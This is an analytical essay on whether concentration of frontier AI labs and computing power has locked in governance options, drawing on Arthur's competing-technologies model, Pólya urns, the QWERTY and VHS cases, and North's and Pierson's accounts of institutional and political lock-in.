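# Path dependence and lock-in in the governance of frontier AI and computing power

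## The question and the argument in five premises

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and few owners hold the computing power that such systems need. Researchers in economics, law and political science ask whether this concentration already limits how societies can govern the technology. Their worry draws on the older idea of path dependence, which means that the outcome of a process depends on the events along the way, including early and small ones. Such a process can end in lock-in, a state that it will not leave by itself and that people can leave only with great effort or expense. The boldest version of the worry is that leaving the outcome for AI to private owners and competition is already impossible.

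### Labs, computing power and regimes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike software built for a single job, a general-purpose model can summarise a contract, write computer code and answer a chemistry question. A frontier lab is a company, or part of one, that trains frontier AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is an example.

Compute is the chips, data centres and power that labs use to train and run AI models. Training needs so much of it because of how the method works. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights. During training the model predicts the next piece of a text, software measures the error, and every weight shifts slightly to make the error smaller. This happens over and over, across trillions of pieces of text. A common rule of thumb for the total is

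operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × pieces of text.

Training a model with roughly a trillion weights on ten trillion pieces of text takes about 6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. One advanced chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 4,750 years, while 50,000 of them would need about five weeks. Real training runs are of similar size. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the second *International AI Safety Report* that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Systems also need compute after training, and newer ones use more for each answer because they work through intermediate steps first. These demands explain the interest in compute concentration, the degree to which a few firms or states make, own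 or control compute.

A governance regime is a lasting arrangement of ownership, rules and enforcement that determines who may build and deploy frontier AI, and on what terms. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) divides such an arrangement into ownership and the rules that governments impose. In the regime he proposes, one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most cognitive tasks, and investors from around the world can buy shares. The host government sets safety standards, can block a product or halt development until the company meets them, and promises not to seize the firm. Bostrom thought the situation in mid-2025 was already fairly close to this.

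### Desirable but not feasible

A regime is feasible if some coalition has the power to adopt it and can then enforce and sustain it without too great a burden. Many attractive regimes are not feasible by this definition. An AGI project under the United Nations, for example, would be inclusive. It could in principle represent nearly everyone, whereas by Bostrom's count a project nationalised by the United States would shut 95.8% of the world's population out of ownership and influence. But Bostrom gives a UN project little chance. The governments and investors who now hold the power and the money would have to support a project that may not serve their interests, and the treaty negotiations might take a long time. Once running, the project would have to keep secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries and keep pace with faster private rivals. Bostrom is defending a competing model, which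 is a reason to discount his pessimism somewhat, but these obstacles don't depend on whether his model is good.

Obstacles of this kind can change over time. In *Feasibility Four Ways*, the political theorist Alan Hamlin (2017) distinguishes what is feasible absolutely from what is feasible given the knowledge and circumstances of a time. Space flight was infeasible in the relative sense in the early twentieth century, although the laws of physics allowed it. A joint international AI project could likewise become feasible if the United States and China both came to think that racing was too dangerous, though Bostrom considers the prospect remote for now.

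Hamlin adds that measures may each be feasible alone but not together. This matters especially for regimes, because a regime is a bundle of measures. For instance, close competition between labs and a long voluntary pause for safety work are both conceivable, but a lab with rivals just behind it would find it much harder to pause.

### The five premises

The argument that concentration has already closed off the market option draws its parts from several literatures. In order, it runs as follows.

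1. Some processes make an early structure hard to leave.
2. Frontier AI starts from a concentrated structure.
3. The leaders' advantages reinforce themselves.
4. The structure limits which governance regimes anyone can adopt and enforce.
5. A purely market outcome, one left to private owners and competition, needs conditions that the structure excludes.

Conclusion: the structure rules out purely market outcomes.

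Premises 2 and 5 alone would show only that a purely market outcome is unavailable today. Premises 1 and 3 extend the claim to the future by giving a reason to expect the concentration to last. Premise 4 addresses the objection that a government could break up the concentration and so restore the missing conditions.

The claim about early structures is modest, and hardly anyone disputes it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) follows the political scientist Paul Pierson in tracing lock-in to coordination effects, sunk costs, organisational routines and small accidents, often more than to the winner's technical superiority. Whether frontier AI follows this pattern is a separate question. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) says only that AI infrastructure may generate increasing returns and lock-in, so societies should assess it before the dependencies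 harden. An essay in Lawfare instead treats AI as a probable critical juncture, a short period in which choices are unusually open and have lasting effects. If that describes the present better, the structure is not yet locked in.

Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, supports the premise of a concentrated start by comparing AI with the internet. An American defence agency set the internet's early research agenda, federal agencies defined its protocols, and private firms later moved into a framework that the state had designed. With AI, a small number of technology firms already held the data, the talent and eventually the compute before anyone raised the question of governance. Kim cites the Stanford AI Index's finding that industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024. This shows that most of the builders are private, but not that they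 are few, since a hundred small firms could produce the same share. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law article, provides better support. It documents concentration within and across several layers of the industry, though it grants that the market for AI applications appears to be booming. The premise therefore seems safer for models and hardware than for the products built on them.

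According to the same article, machine learning has some traits of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply at lower total cost than two or more could. A report from RAND, an American policy research organisation, makes a stronger claim about self-reinforcement. It introduces the idea of a "decisive economic advantage", in which better AI leads to wider use, wider use pays for reinvestment, and the gap grows until rivals can no longer close it through policy or competition. RAND's model gives the argument only limited support, because it yields convergence under some conditions and runaway leads under others, and because it compares blocs rather than labs. One bloc could pull permanently ahead while several labs inside it kept competing fiercely.

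There is also evidence against self-reinforcement. Bengio and colleagues describe distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This lets followers acquire advanced capabilities cheaply, sometimes even from models whose weights are secret. They also report that newer methods of training across many sites have made much AI development less dependent on large central facilities. But distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself carry a follower past the leader, though it does make the lead less valuable.

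The step from market structure to politics is probably the most contestable. Kim argues that governments outside the foundational layer of a technology lose influence over how firms build it and lose sight of where it is going. Yet she takes her remedy from genetically modified crops, where governments in the 1990s decided which organisms could enter the food supply and who had to demonstrate safety, without running competing research programmes. Concentration can even help a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that frontier development is relatively legible to the law because so few firms do it, which spares the state a massive early build-up of capacity. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* adds that the US government could still tax or expropriate the leading labs. Market structure therefore plausibly closes off some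 regimes and makes others easier. This is enough to support the premise that it "limits" the available regimes, but leaves open whether a policy to restore competition is among those lost.

On a strict reading of "purely market", the last premise would require that new firms can enter, that customers can switch, and that the state does not intervene in the result. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) outlines how all three conditions could fail. In his scenario, governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals give AI companies their own legal sphere, the companies absorb much of the economy, and security concerns then turn them into public-private partnerships inside the security state. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk that depends on how hard it is for others to catch up with the leading models, which brings the argument back to premise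 3.

A looser reading requires only private ownership and some rivalry under public rules. The premise looks weak on that reading, since Bostrom recommends a corporate regime largely because it is so close to the present arrangement. On his account, the concentration that may exclude open competition could make continued private ownership the easiest regime to adopt.

### Impossible, costly or unlikely

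"Ruled out" can express three claims of very different strength. Political philosophers have a similar dispute over "infeasible", and Southwood's *The feasibility issue* sorts the rival accounts into those based on possibility, cost and probability.

A purely market outcome is impossible only if no course of action open to anyone leads there from the present. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith tie outright infeasibility to hard constraints, which nobody can breach in any circumstances. Showing that such a constraint exists would take something close to a proof, which would identify a condition that every purely market outcome requires and explain why no one could bring it about. Natural monopoly would not be enough, because it would make competition wasteful, and people sometimes fund wasteful competition. A single comparable industry that began as concentrated and became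 competitive without state direction would also refute the general rule behind the claim of impossibility.

Anyone who claims that such an outcome is costly accepts that a route to it exists. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, draws a similar distinction between path dependence, which can make one future choice more costly than another, and lock-in in the strict sense, which makes the alternatives unattainable. Evidence for the claim would consist of estimates of what it would cost to duplicate the data centres, how much efficiency a break-up would sacrifice, and who would pay. The same estimates would be needed for the other regimes because, as Southwood argues against purely cost-based accounts of feasibility, an option with very high costs may still deserve consideration when every alternative costs more.

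Low probability is the weakest of the three claims. In one of Southwood's examples, Australia could invade Tuvalu but almost certainly will not. Brennan and Southwood earlier proposed asking whether an agent would be reasonably likely to succeed if it tried. By that test, the Australian government can resettle refugees onshore, though it is strongly disposed not to, but it cannot eradicate recreational drugs however hard it tries. Applying the test to AI requires separate evidence on whether governments and challengers have any incentive to open the market and on how often similar attempts have worked.

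The test fits awkwardly in one respect, because no single actor could try to bring about a market outcome. It would emerge from many firms and several governments, and Southwood points out that each member of a group may be able to do its part while the group remains unable to act together. The record of whole economies is therefore more informative than that of single decisions. The post-communist transitions are the usual test case because more than twenty countries left central planning within a few years of one another, from broadly similar structures, and arrived at visibly different results. However, the sociologist Ivan Szelenyi, in *Capitalisms After Communism*, calls the way private fortunes formed there unique among transitions to capitalism, so anyone who applies the lesson to AI first has to argue that the two cases are alike.

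## What path dependence and lock-in mean

The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the best-known version of the first premise, that some processes make an early structure hard to leave. He asked what happens when two new technologies compete to replace an old one and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, answered with a model simple enough to work through by hand. Economists were slow to accept it. According to IIASA, the Austrian institute that issued the working paper, publication took six years and fourteen rewrites, and the final version appeared in 1989. The article has since received more than 13,000 citations, according to the social scientist Scott Page in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

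### Two technologies compete

In the model, people arrive at the market one at a time. Each has an old machine that has just worn out, so each must choose technology A or technology B at once and then keep it. Half of them, the R users, get 10 from A and 8 from B before anyone else has adopted either. The S users get 8 from A and 10 from B. Every earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value, for instance because its makers learn from experience. An R user therefore compares

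value of A = 10 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of A

value of B = 8 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of B

and picks the larger. The R user's natural preference for A is worth 2, and a lead of 20 adopters for B cancels it exactly. Once B leads by more than 20, R users choose B as well. S users were choosing it already, so every new arrival now lengthens B's lead and the market has locked in.

| B's lead over A | R user's gain from B over A | S user's gain from B over A | What the next arrival chooses |
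|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | +2 | R takes A, S takes B |
| 10 | −1 | +3 | R takes A, S takes B |
| 20 | 0 | +4 | R is indifferent, S takes B |
| 21 | +0.1 | +4.1 | Both take B |
| 100 | +8 | +12 | Both take B |

Until then, only the order of arrival decides which technology is ahead. The next person is equally likely to be an R or an S user, so the lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the race as a case of "gambler's ruin", the textbook problem of a player who bets until he has lost or won everything. If indifferent users follow their natural preference, the race ends when one side leads by 21, and a technology that is ahead by k adopters wins with probability (21 + k)/42. A lead of 10 gives a 74% chance of winning, and a lead of 20 gives 98%. From a level start, the race lasts 441 adopters on average. A chance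 run of S users can therefore make their preferred technology win permanently, even though R and S users are equally common overall. Arthur calls such influences "small events" because they are too fine for an observer of the market to know about in advance.

Escaping lock-in is possible but costly. When B leads by 100, a subsidy of 5 for choosing A changes nobody's choice, because even R users would do better with B. A subsidy of just over 12 would persuade everyone to choose A. If a government paid it to 121 adopters in a row, A would lead by 21 and the market would lock in to A. Arthur concluded that a government would find it hard to keep two such technologies in balance, since small subsidies achieve nothing and large ones drive out the current leader.

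An observer who knows all the payoffs can also predict from the outset that one technology will take the whole market, but not which one. This distinction matters when applying the model to frontier AI, where one claim is that a few organizations will continue to control the industry and another is that a particular lab will lead it. The argument in five premises needs only the first claim, so accidents in the history of individual labs, such as a well-timed product launch, may matter less to it than they seem to.

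But the prediction of a single winner depends on the assumptions. If each adopter lowered a technology's value by 0.1 instead of raising it, users would drift towards whichever technology was behind, and the market would end up split evenly. Even with increasing returns, both technologies can survive if the returns stop increasing soon enough. Suppose the bonus from earlier adopters stops growing at 1.5. An R user then gets at least 10 from A and never more than 9.5 from B, so R users stay with A however popular B becomes. Whether the advantages of scale in AI keep growing or level off is therefore as important as whether they exist.

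Arthur's model also assumes that nobody owns A or B, sets a price or pays people to switch. He noted that patented and proprietary techniques don't meet this condition, and most leading AI models are proprietary. The model is therefore better evidence that lock-in can happen among rational users than that it will happen among labs.

### What a head start is worth

Arthur's market has a sharp threshold, but a lead can matter a great deal without one. The standard illustration is the Pólya urn, which starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) suggests thinking of a society that keeps adding institutions, with maroon balls representing market-based ones and brown balls bureaucratic ones.

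The probability of two maroon draws in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, as is the probability of two brown draws, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After two draws, then, the urn is equally likely to hold one, two or three maroon balls. In general, after n draws there are n + 1 possible mixtures, each with probability 1/(n + 1). The maroon share eventually settles down, but every final share is equally likely, so it is as likely to settle between 0 and 10% as between 45 and 55%.

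Now suppose that the first eight draws all come up maroon, which leaves nine maroon balls against one brown. The urn's future is the same as if somebody had filled it that way to begin with. Each possible long-run maroon share x now counts in proportion to x⁸, the chance of eight maroon draws in a row when the share is x. So

probability that brown ends above half = ∫ 9x⁸ dx from 0 to ½ = 0.5⁹ ≈ 0.002

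or about 0.2%, one chance in 512. This is a good picture of an outcome that is very unlikely but not ruled out. At every stage the next ball could be brown, and a long enough run of brown draws would reverse the lead.

The odds depend on how many balls are already in the urn, as well as on the leader's share. An urn with 90 maroon balls and 10 brown ones also starts at 90% maroon, but each new ball changes its proportions much less, and the chance that brown ends above half falls to roughly three in a billion billion. Page describes a variant whose proportions never settle, because each draw adds twice as many balls as the draw before, so every addition is about as large as everything already in the urn. A 90% share of a small stock of chips is therefore weak evidence about who will own a much larger stock later. Inferring lock-in from market shares in a fast-growing industry also requires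 estimating how large the next round of investment will be relative to what the leaders have already built.

Ruling brown out altogether requires a different rule. In what Page calls the Founder Process, someone removes the other ball after the first draw, so all later draws have the same colour as the first. The equivalent in AI would be something that shuts out every challenger, such as a legal ban on new labs or exclusive control of an input that nobody can replace. Large market shares can justify a figure like 0.2%, or a much smaller one, but never zero.

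### Early events and long-run outcomes

Page wrote his essay partly because he thought "path dependence" had become a fashionable way of saying that history matters. The term is still used loosely. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) expects new "path dependencies" as AI systems take over the production of software, explaining that control over the means of producing it becomes strategic. That may well be right, but it describes reliance on whoever holds those means rather than an outcome that depends on a sequence of events.

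Page distinguishes two ways history can matter. A process is outcome-dependent if what happens in one period depends on what happened in earlier periods. It is equilibrium-dependent if the long-run pattern of outcomes also depends on what happened earlier. Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but not the reverse.

In Page's Balancing Process, each draw from an urn of maroon and brown balls adds a ball of the opposite colour. A run of maroon draws makes brown more likely next time, so the past affects the next draw, but the urn always tends towards an equal mix. Page suggests the westward settlement of the United States as a historical parallel. Which region filled up in 1852 depended on where people had moved in the years just before, but settlers would probably have reached California even without the gold rush. An AI market could behave the same way. If a lab's success attracted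 enough rival investors and antitrust cases, this year's leader would depend on last year's events, but the market's long-run structure would not.

The Ergodic Theorem makes equilibrium dependence hard to establish. If a process has a finite number of states, the rules for moving between them never change, and some chain of moves, however improbable, leads from any state to any other, then the process has only one long-run distribution, and early events don't affect it. Anyone who claims that history matters in the long run must deny at least one of these conditions. The claim that a market outcome for AI is impossible denies the third. Page warns that this is harder to prove than it sounds, because the proof has to rule out every path to that outcome. He also concedes that a process with very many states may take so long to reach its equilibrium that the prediction is meaningless. This matters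 for policy, where an outcome 300 years away is practically irrelevant.

Self-reinforcement, the third premise, does not settle the matter either. Page shows that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to affect the long run. In one of his urns, drawing a colour always makes that colour more likely next time, but the reinforcement for brown is so much stronger that brown always takes over. He thinks petrol cars won in a similar way. Steam, electric and petrol cars all benefited from increasing returns, but drivers could carry petrol in a can and most Americans lived outside the cities, so Page expects petrol to win almost every time if history were rerun. Arthur was less sure. He argued that petrol gained its decisive edge between 1896 and 1898, when one or two designs were temporarily better than existing steam cars, and that a fully developed steam car might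 have been preferable. The disagreement is hard to resolve because nobody can rerun the 1890s. But if Page is right, an industry can have positive feedback and still reach a result that early accidents were very unlikely to change.

Page argues that early choices usually matter because they exclude other choices. If households were willing to own two typewriters with different keyboards, he suggests, early sales of one keyboard would make it more popular without hurting the other, and everyone would eventually own both. The keyboards start to compete when a household has money, space or patience for only one. Similarly, a company can use two AI models side by side, but labs must compete for chips when supply is limited. On this view, the evidence for lock-in should be stronger in hardware than among users, as long as switching between models stays easy.

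### Fixed by the start or by the path

The historical sociologists Jack Goldstone and James Mahoney argue that an outcome is path-dependent, in the strict sense, only if the starting conditions left more than one outcome possible and later events that were at least partly a matter of chance selected one of them. If the starting conditions allowed only one outcome, those conditions are enough to explain it, and Goldstone and Mahoney object to calling it path-dependent.

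Page similarly distinguishes early path dependence from sensitivity to initial conditions. The latter belongs to deterministic systems, in which the same start always gives the same result but tiny differences in the start can grow into enormous ones. Early path dependence involves chance, and the first few outcomes change the probabilities of later ones without determining them.

The argument in five premises about AI labs uses the vocabulary of path dependence, but it concludes that the starting structure excludes a market outcome whatever labs and governments do next. That is dependence on initial conditions. Someone claiming path dependence would have to say that a market outcome was once possible, name the events that ruled it out, and explain why those events could have gone differently. Path dependence requires that several outcomes were possible at the start, so there is some tension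 in using it to show that one of them was excluded from the beginning.

The two claims can both be true if they refer to different starting points. In Arthur's market, the winner is path-dependent as of the first adopter but fixed once B leads by 21. Similarly, chance and early decisions could have concentrated the AI industry, and the concentration could now be self-sustaining. The important question is then whether the industry has already passed its equivalent of the 21-adopter lead. If new labs caught up, that would count against the view that the start fixed everything, but under path dependence it would show only that the industry had not yet reached the threshold.

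### QWERTY and the three degrees

The most famous supposed case of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. As Arthur tells the history, many early machines had their keys in alphabetical order, and the bars that struck the paper kept jamming. In 1873 Christopher Sholes reduced the problem with the arrangement that now begins QWERTY, and Remington produced about a thousand of his machines. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout and schools taught it. David (1985) drew a general argument about path dependence from this case in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Typists' skills had to match the machines, training everyone on one layout had economies of scale, and investments in skills and machines were hard to reverse. August Dvorak's rival layout of 1932 then failed to spread because few machines had it, so few people learned it, which in turn kept the number of machines low.

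David argued that this was a mistake as well as an accident. He repeated a claim that typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout recovered the cost within ten days of starting, and he blamed decentralised decisions for keeping the wrong standard in place. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis disputed the evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their later reply, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), argued that writers on path dependence were conflating three claims of different strength, and using the obvious truth of the weak ones to make the strong one sound plausible.

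- First-degree path dependence: an early choice has lasting effects, but nobody loses by it. If two video formats are equally good, it doesn't matter which one a country ends up with.
- Second-degree path dependence: people come to regret the choice, but they could not have known better when they made it.
- Third-degree path dependence: a better arrangement is or was feasible, the necessary information was available, and people took the worse path anyway.

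Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third as a market failure, and it requires an error that somebody could have avoided at the time or can still correct. QWERTY would qualify if David's ten-day claim were true, since employers would be passing up an easy gain year after year. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, argues that QWERTY and foreign relatives such as the French AZERTY were highly efficient answers to the needs and technical problems of their own settings. This weakens the description of QWERTY as an accident, though a layout that suited mechanical typewriters might still be second best on a modern keyboard.

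The crucial test is remediability, a term that Liebowitz and Margolis take from the economist Oliver Williamson. A critic has to identify a specific policy whose benefits exceed its costs, including the cost of administering it, and not just compare the world with an imagined ideal. If ten million people would all gain from switching standards together, but getting them to switch would cost more than they would gain, there is no failure to correct.

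This is a sensible discipline for reformers, and the AI debate could use more of it. But it makes market failure rare partly by definition, since almost any obstacle to a better outcome can count as a cost of reaching it. The test is also easier to apply in hindsight. In a young industry nobody yet knows which path is better, and by the time they do, leaving the worse one may be too expensive to pass the test. David's *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997) rejected the classification as of limited use at best for studying history and misleading for economic policy.

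Liebowitz and Margolis have a stronger argument for why third-degree errors should be uncommon. In an example they take from Arthur, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, but B becomes better than A after thirty adoptions. People who consider only their own immediate payoff all choose A. But if a firm owns B and sees its potential, it can pay the first adopter a little over 6 to choose B, subsidise the next few and recover the money from later customers. The error persists only if somebody can recognise the better path but nobody finds a way to profit from it. Liebowitz and Margolis consider these conditions very restrictive.

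Their main evidence is the contest between video formats. Sony launched Betamax in April 1975 and had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years. RCA's first VHS machines arrived in the summer of 1977 and recorded for four hours, compared with two for Betamax. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, and by more than two to one by mid-1979. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. In four reviews by *Consumer Reports*, VHS had the better picture twice and Betamax once, with no difference in the fourth, though IIASA still describes Betamax as the technologically better format. Even in a market with strong network effects, Betamax's early lead did not make up for its shorter recording time.

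The VHS case is a reason not to assume that an early lead in AI will be permanent. It is less encouraging for small challengers, because Matsushita, RCA and several other large manufacturers backed VHS and could match Sony's price cuts. A frontier lab can also subsidise early customers, but only if investors will fund the losses, and the leading labs can do the same. If one large company replaced another as leader, the industry would remain just as concentrated.

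Another reason not to rely too heavily on the three degrees is that they measure efficiency, not who ends up with power. If a few large labs are the cheapest way to build frontier AI, the resulting structure would be first-degree path dependence at most, with no market failure, but it could still make many governance regimes unattainable. The argument in five premises depends on concentration lasting, whether or not it is wasteful.

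### The hardware lottery

AI research may have its own case of lock-in. The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks, the method behind today's frontier models, spend most of their computing time multiplying large grids of numbers. This work splits into many small calculations that a chip can do at the same time. Graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed largely for video games, turned out to be much better at this than ordinary processors. Neural networks had existed for decades when researchers began running them widely on graphics chips around 2012, and the results improved dramatically.

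Chipmakers then designed new hardware around the same operations, and programmers wrote tools for that hardware. A researcher whose idea needs a different kind of calculation must now run slow experiments on unsuitable chips, and disappointing results make it harder to raise money for suitable ones. Success makes one approach more attractive, and because money and factory capacity are limited, less is left for the others. Page considers these two effects most powerful together.

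It is much harder to say whether the field has made a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss the similar claim that electric cars would be better than petrol ones today if engineers had worked on batteries throughout the twentieth century. They call this hypothetical path dependence and point out that nobody can refute it because it depends on what people would have learned from research they never did. The same problem applies to claims about methods that lost the hardware lottery. Some might have overtaken neural networks with ten years of suitable chips, and others would probably have failed on any hardware. Building chips for a neglected method would show how well it works now, but not how far it would have come with the attention that neural networks received.

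## How rules and institutions lock in

Liebowitz and Margolis expected markets to escape most bad paths because the owner of a promising technology can subsidise its first users and recover the money later. Laws and public bodies have no owner who can do this. Pierson (2000) argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that private investors cannot use patents or venture capital to profit from building a country's basic economic institutions. Far-sighted financial markets are largely a product of those institutions, so they can do little to help create them. If Pierson is right, the rules on who may build and deploy frontier AI could prove harder to change than any particular lab's lead.

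### Rules, players and skills

The economist Douglass North gave the standard account of how rules lock in in his 1990 book. His later restatement, *Institutional Change*, compares institutions to the rules of a game and organisations to the players. Institutions include formal laws, informal norms and the ways people enforce both. The players may be firms, political parties, regulators or universities.

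The rules determine which activities are profitable, and therefore which organisations people set up. Each organisation then learns whatever helps it survive. Organisations invest in getting better at whatever brings the highest returns, whether that is piracy or productive work. They also press governments to fund the kinds of knowledge they need. Because they have adapted to the rules, they have a stake in keeping them.

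North doesn't think this stops all change. The head of an organisation compares what the organisation could gain from a better deal under the existing rules with what it could gain by spending money to change them. But the more rules a reform changes, the more people lose by it and oppose it, so reformers focus on where resistance is weakest. The usual result is a series of small changes that suit existing organisations. Suppose a law required independent safety tests before the release of any frontier model. Testing companies would spring up and labs would hire compliance staff. The testing companies and compliance staff might accept stricter tests, but they would have reason to oppose replacing the tests with a system in which labs paid for the harm they caused, even if that system worked better.

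North's main illustration is American land policy. In the 1780s Congress passed three ordinances on public lands. The Northwest Ordinance of 1787 provided for outright private ownership, set out how territories would become states, and banned slavery in the region. As land rose in value, new interests formed. Squatters organised clubs to stop outsiders from outbidding them for the plots they had settled, and eventually won a legal right to buy those plots first. Congress reduced the minimum plot size and later, under the Homestead Act, gave land away. North concludes that the ordinances of the 1780s were decisive for the long-run path because they had made political and economic dealings easy.

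The story is plausible, but we cannot tell from one country's history whether different ordinances would have led to a different outcome. North also traces many of the provisions to English practice and the colonial charters. To that extent, the outcome depended on the colonies' initial conditions, which is different from path dependence. North credits the path with more than three centuries of growth and does not treat it as a mistake, though he counts slaves and Native Americans among those it harmed.

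### Why staying put becomes more rewarding

Arthur had listed four sources of increasing returns in technology, and North argued that institutions have all of them. AI rules could have them too:

- Set-up costs: a new AI regulator must hire specialists and design tests before it is of any use. Keeping it going is cheap compared with founding a replacement.
- Learning: officials and companies get better at working with rules they know, and find improvements along the way.
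- Coordination: a rule becomes more useful as others adopt it. A lab that sells in thirty countries benefits if all of them accept the same safety report.
- Adaptive expectations: people prepare for the rules they expect to last. If labs expect licensing to prevail, they will organise themselves for it, which makes licensing easier to introduce.

Set-up costs can preserve an inferior rule. Suppose two licensing systems, A and B, each cost $100 million to set up, but A costs $10 million a year to run and B only $8 million. A government that has neither should choose B. A government that already has A would have to spend $100 million to save $2 million a year, so it would need 50 years to break even, ignoring interest. If practice then brought A's running costs down to $8 million, switching would save nothing. Economists usually tell people to ignore money they have already spent, but Pierson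 argues that this misses the point here because the earlier investment is still producing benefits that any replacement would have to match.

North expected lock-in to be strongest where many rules and organisations fit together. In AI, these rules include many laws that never mention the technology, such as the property, contract and company law that already determines who controls a data centre or a set of model weights. A country without an AI statute therefore still has rules that govern AI, and they are probably well entrenched.

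Competition between organisations affects how long a set of interconnected rules stays unchanged. North argues in *Institutions and the Performance of Economies Over Time* that organisations with secure monopolies don't need to improve, so they invest less in new knowledge and the rules remain stable. Vigorous competition speeds up institutional change, though not necessarily for the better. It is unclear which description fits frontier AI, because a market can be concentrated and fiercely competitive at the same time. Three or four labs competing closely could change the rules faster than a hundred labs under little competitive pressure.

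### Why politics may lock in more readily

Pierson extended the argument from economic institutions to politics in general. He uses "path dependence" more narrowly than Page does, only for self-reinforcing processes, and gives four reasons to expect them in politics. Some of these reasons apply to AI rules much more than others.

**Collective action.** A citizen who wants to change a bad law needs the help of many others, whereas an employee with a bad boss can look for another job. Starting a group takes money and effort, and people hesitate to join until they expect others to. Groups that overcome this problem tend to last. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations, nearly all of which had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above 1% for at least five decades and ten were still above it when she wrote.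 This durability is impressive, but the sample includes only groups that had grown very large, and three-quarters of the older ones had fallen below 1%.

The people who would benefit from AI safety rules are numerous and scattered, so they are harder to organise than a handful of labs. Workers may be somewhere in between. *Why do we need social singularity?* points to the Hollywood writers who demanded protective rules on AI in 2023, and suggests that skilled professionals may organise more easily than the workers whom earlier machines displaced. Rules that suit the labs should therefore be easier to keep than rules that restrain them, at least until an opposing group has organised.

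One reason institutions lock in is the density of political rules, which bind even people who dislike them and are difficult or impossible to escape. As people build skills, relationships and careers around these rules, abandoning them becomes harder. The European Union has a binding AI statute and China has binding rules on generative AI, but the United States has relied largely on voluntary risk management. For AI-specific rules, this reason is therefore weakest in the United States, where most of the leading labs are. It is much stronger for older property and contract laws, which anyone who wanted public ownership of American compute would have to contend with first.

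**Using power to gain power.** People with authority can rewrite the rules to give themselves more of it. A small advantage may grow until the weaker side stops contesting decisions, and by then the power is also harder to see. This mechanism applies directly to governments but only indirectly to AI labs, which cannot pass laws and have to influence those who can. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) gives an example from the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament proposed stronger environmental provisions, but negotiators weakened them in the final talks, which the paper presents as a sign of powerful companies' influence. Even if that reading is correct, it shows only the first half of Pierson's loop, in which companies use their power to change the rules. Showing the second half would require evidence that the weaker provisions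 gave those companies more influence over the next law.

**Opacity.** A firm that makes a bad product soon sees its sales fall, but politics has no equivalent of price, and voters or officials who try to judge a policy tend to notice evidence that confirms what they already believe. Opacity is probably the reason for lock-in that fits AI best. Schön and colleagues distinguish the opacity of inherently hard-to-explain models from the opacity companies create by withholding information. They also describe an attribution problem, in which researchers may be able to measure AI's total environmental harm but not assign it to any one model or company. This makes it hard for regulators to tell whether their rules are working.

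Beliefs about AI have had little time to become entrenched. In his Nobel lecture, North described the beliefs behind people's choices as the result of learning that a culture accumulates and passes from one generation to the next. No generation of officials has yet handed down a settled view of frontier AI. Rules can also be easier to undo when their effects are hard to see, because a regulator that cannot prove its rules work may struggle to defend them against a government that wants them gone.

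Pierson adds that political lock-in is hard to reverse once it begins, because competition and learning correct mistakes less effectively in politics than in markets, politicians have short time horizons, and most decision procedures favour the status quo. AI rules may be a partial exception because they are exposed to international competition. Pierson allows that rivalry does discipline institutions in international relations, and a government that thinks its AI rules are helping a foreign rival has a motive to revise them that it lacks for most domestic law. The bias towards the status quo also makes it harder to introduce rules where there are none.

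### Critical junctures

If rules are hard to change in normal times, the occasional opportunities to change them matter more. The political scientists Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome under study. The period must be short compared with the path that follows, so two years of negotiation could qualify if the resulting regime lasted forty years, but not if it lasted three. A critical juncture doesn't have to produce change, because a society can have a real opportunity to change and then restore the old arrangement.

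Capoccia and Kelemen require that decision-makers at a critical juncture had real alternatives. A historian who claims to have found such a juncture should be able to name an option that decision-makers could have adopted, preferably one they seriously considered, and trace what would probably have followed.

The Northwest Ordinance comes close to passing this test. Allowing slavery was an available alternative to the ban, since the territories south of the Ohio River permitted it. According to North, the ban meant that a large proportion of settlers came from New England, and these settlers were more literate than those from other regions, were less often tenants, and supported early investment in public education. Policy in the territories to the south was very different. The two regions also differed in climate and crops, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the ban, but it is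 much better evidence than simply asserting that 1787 was a turning point.

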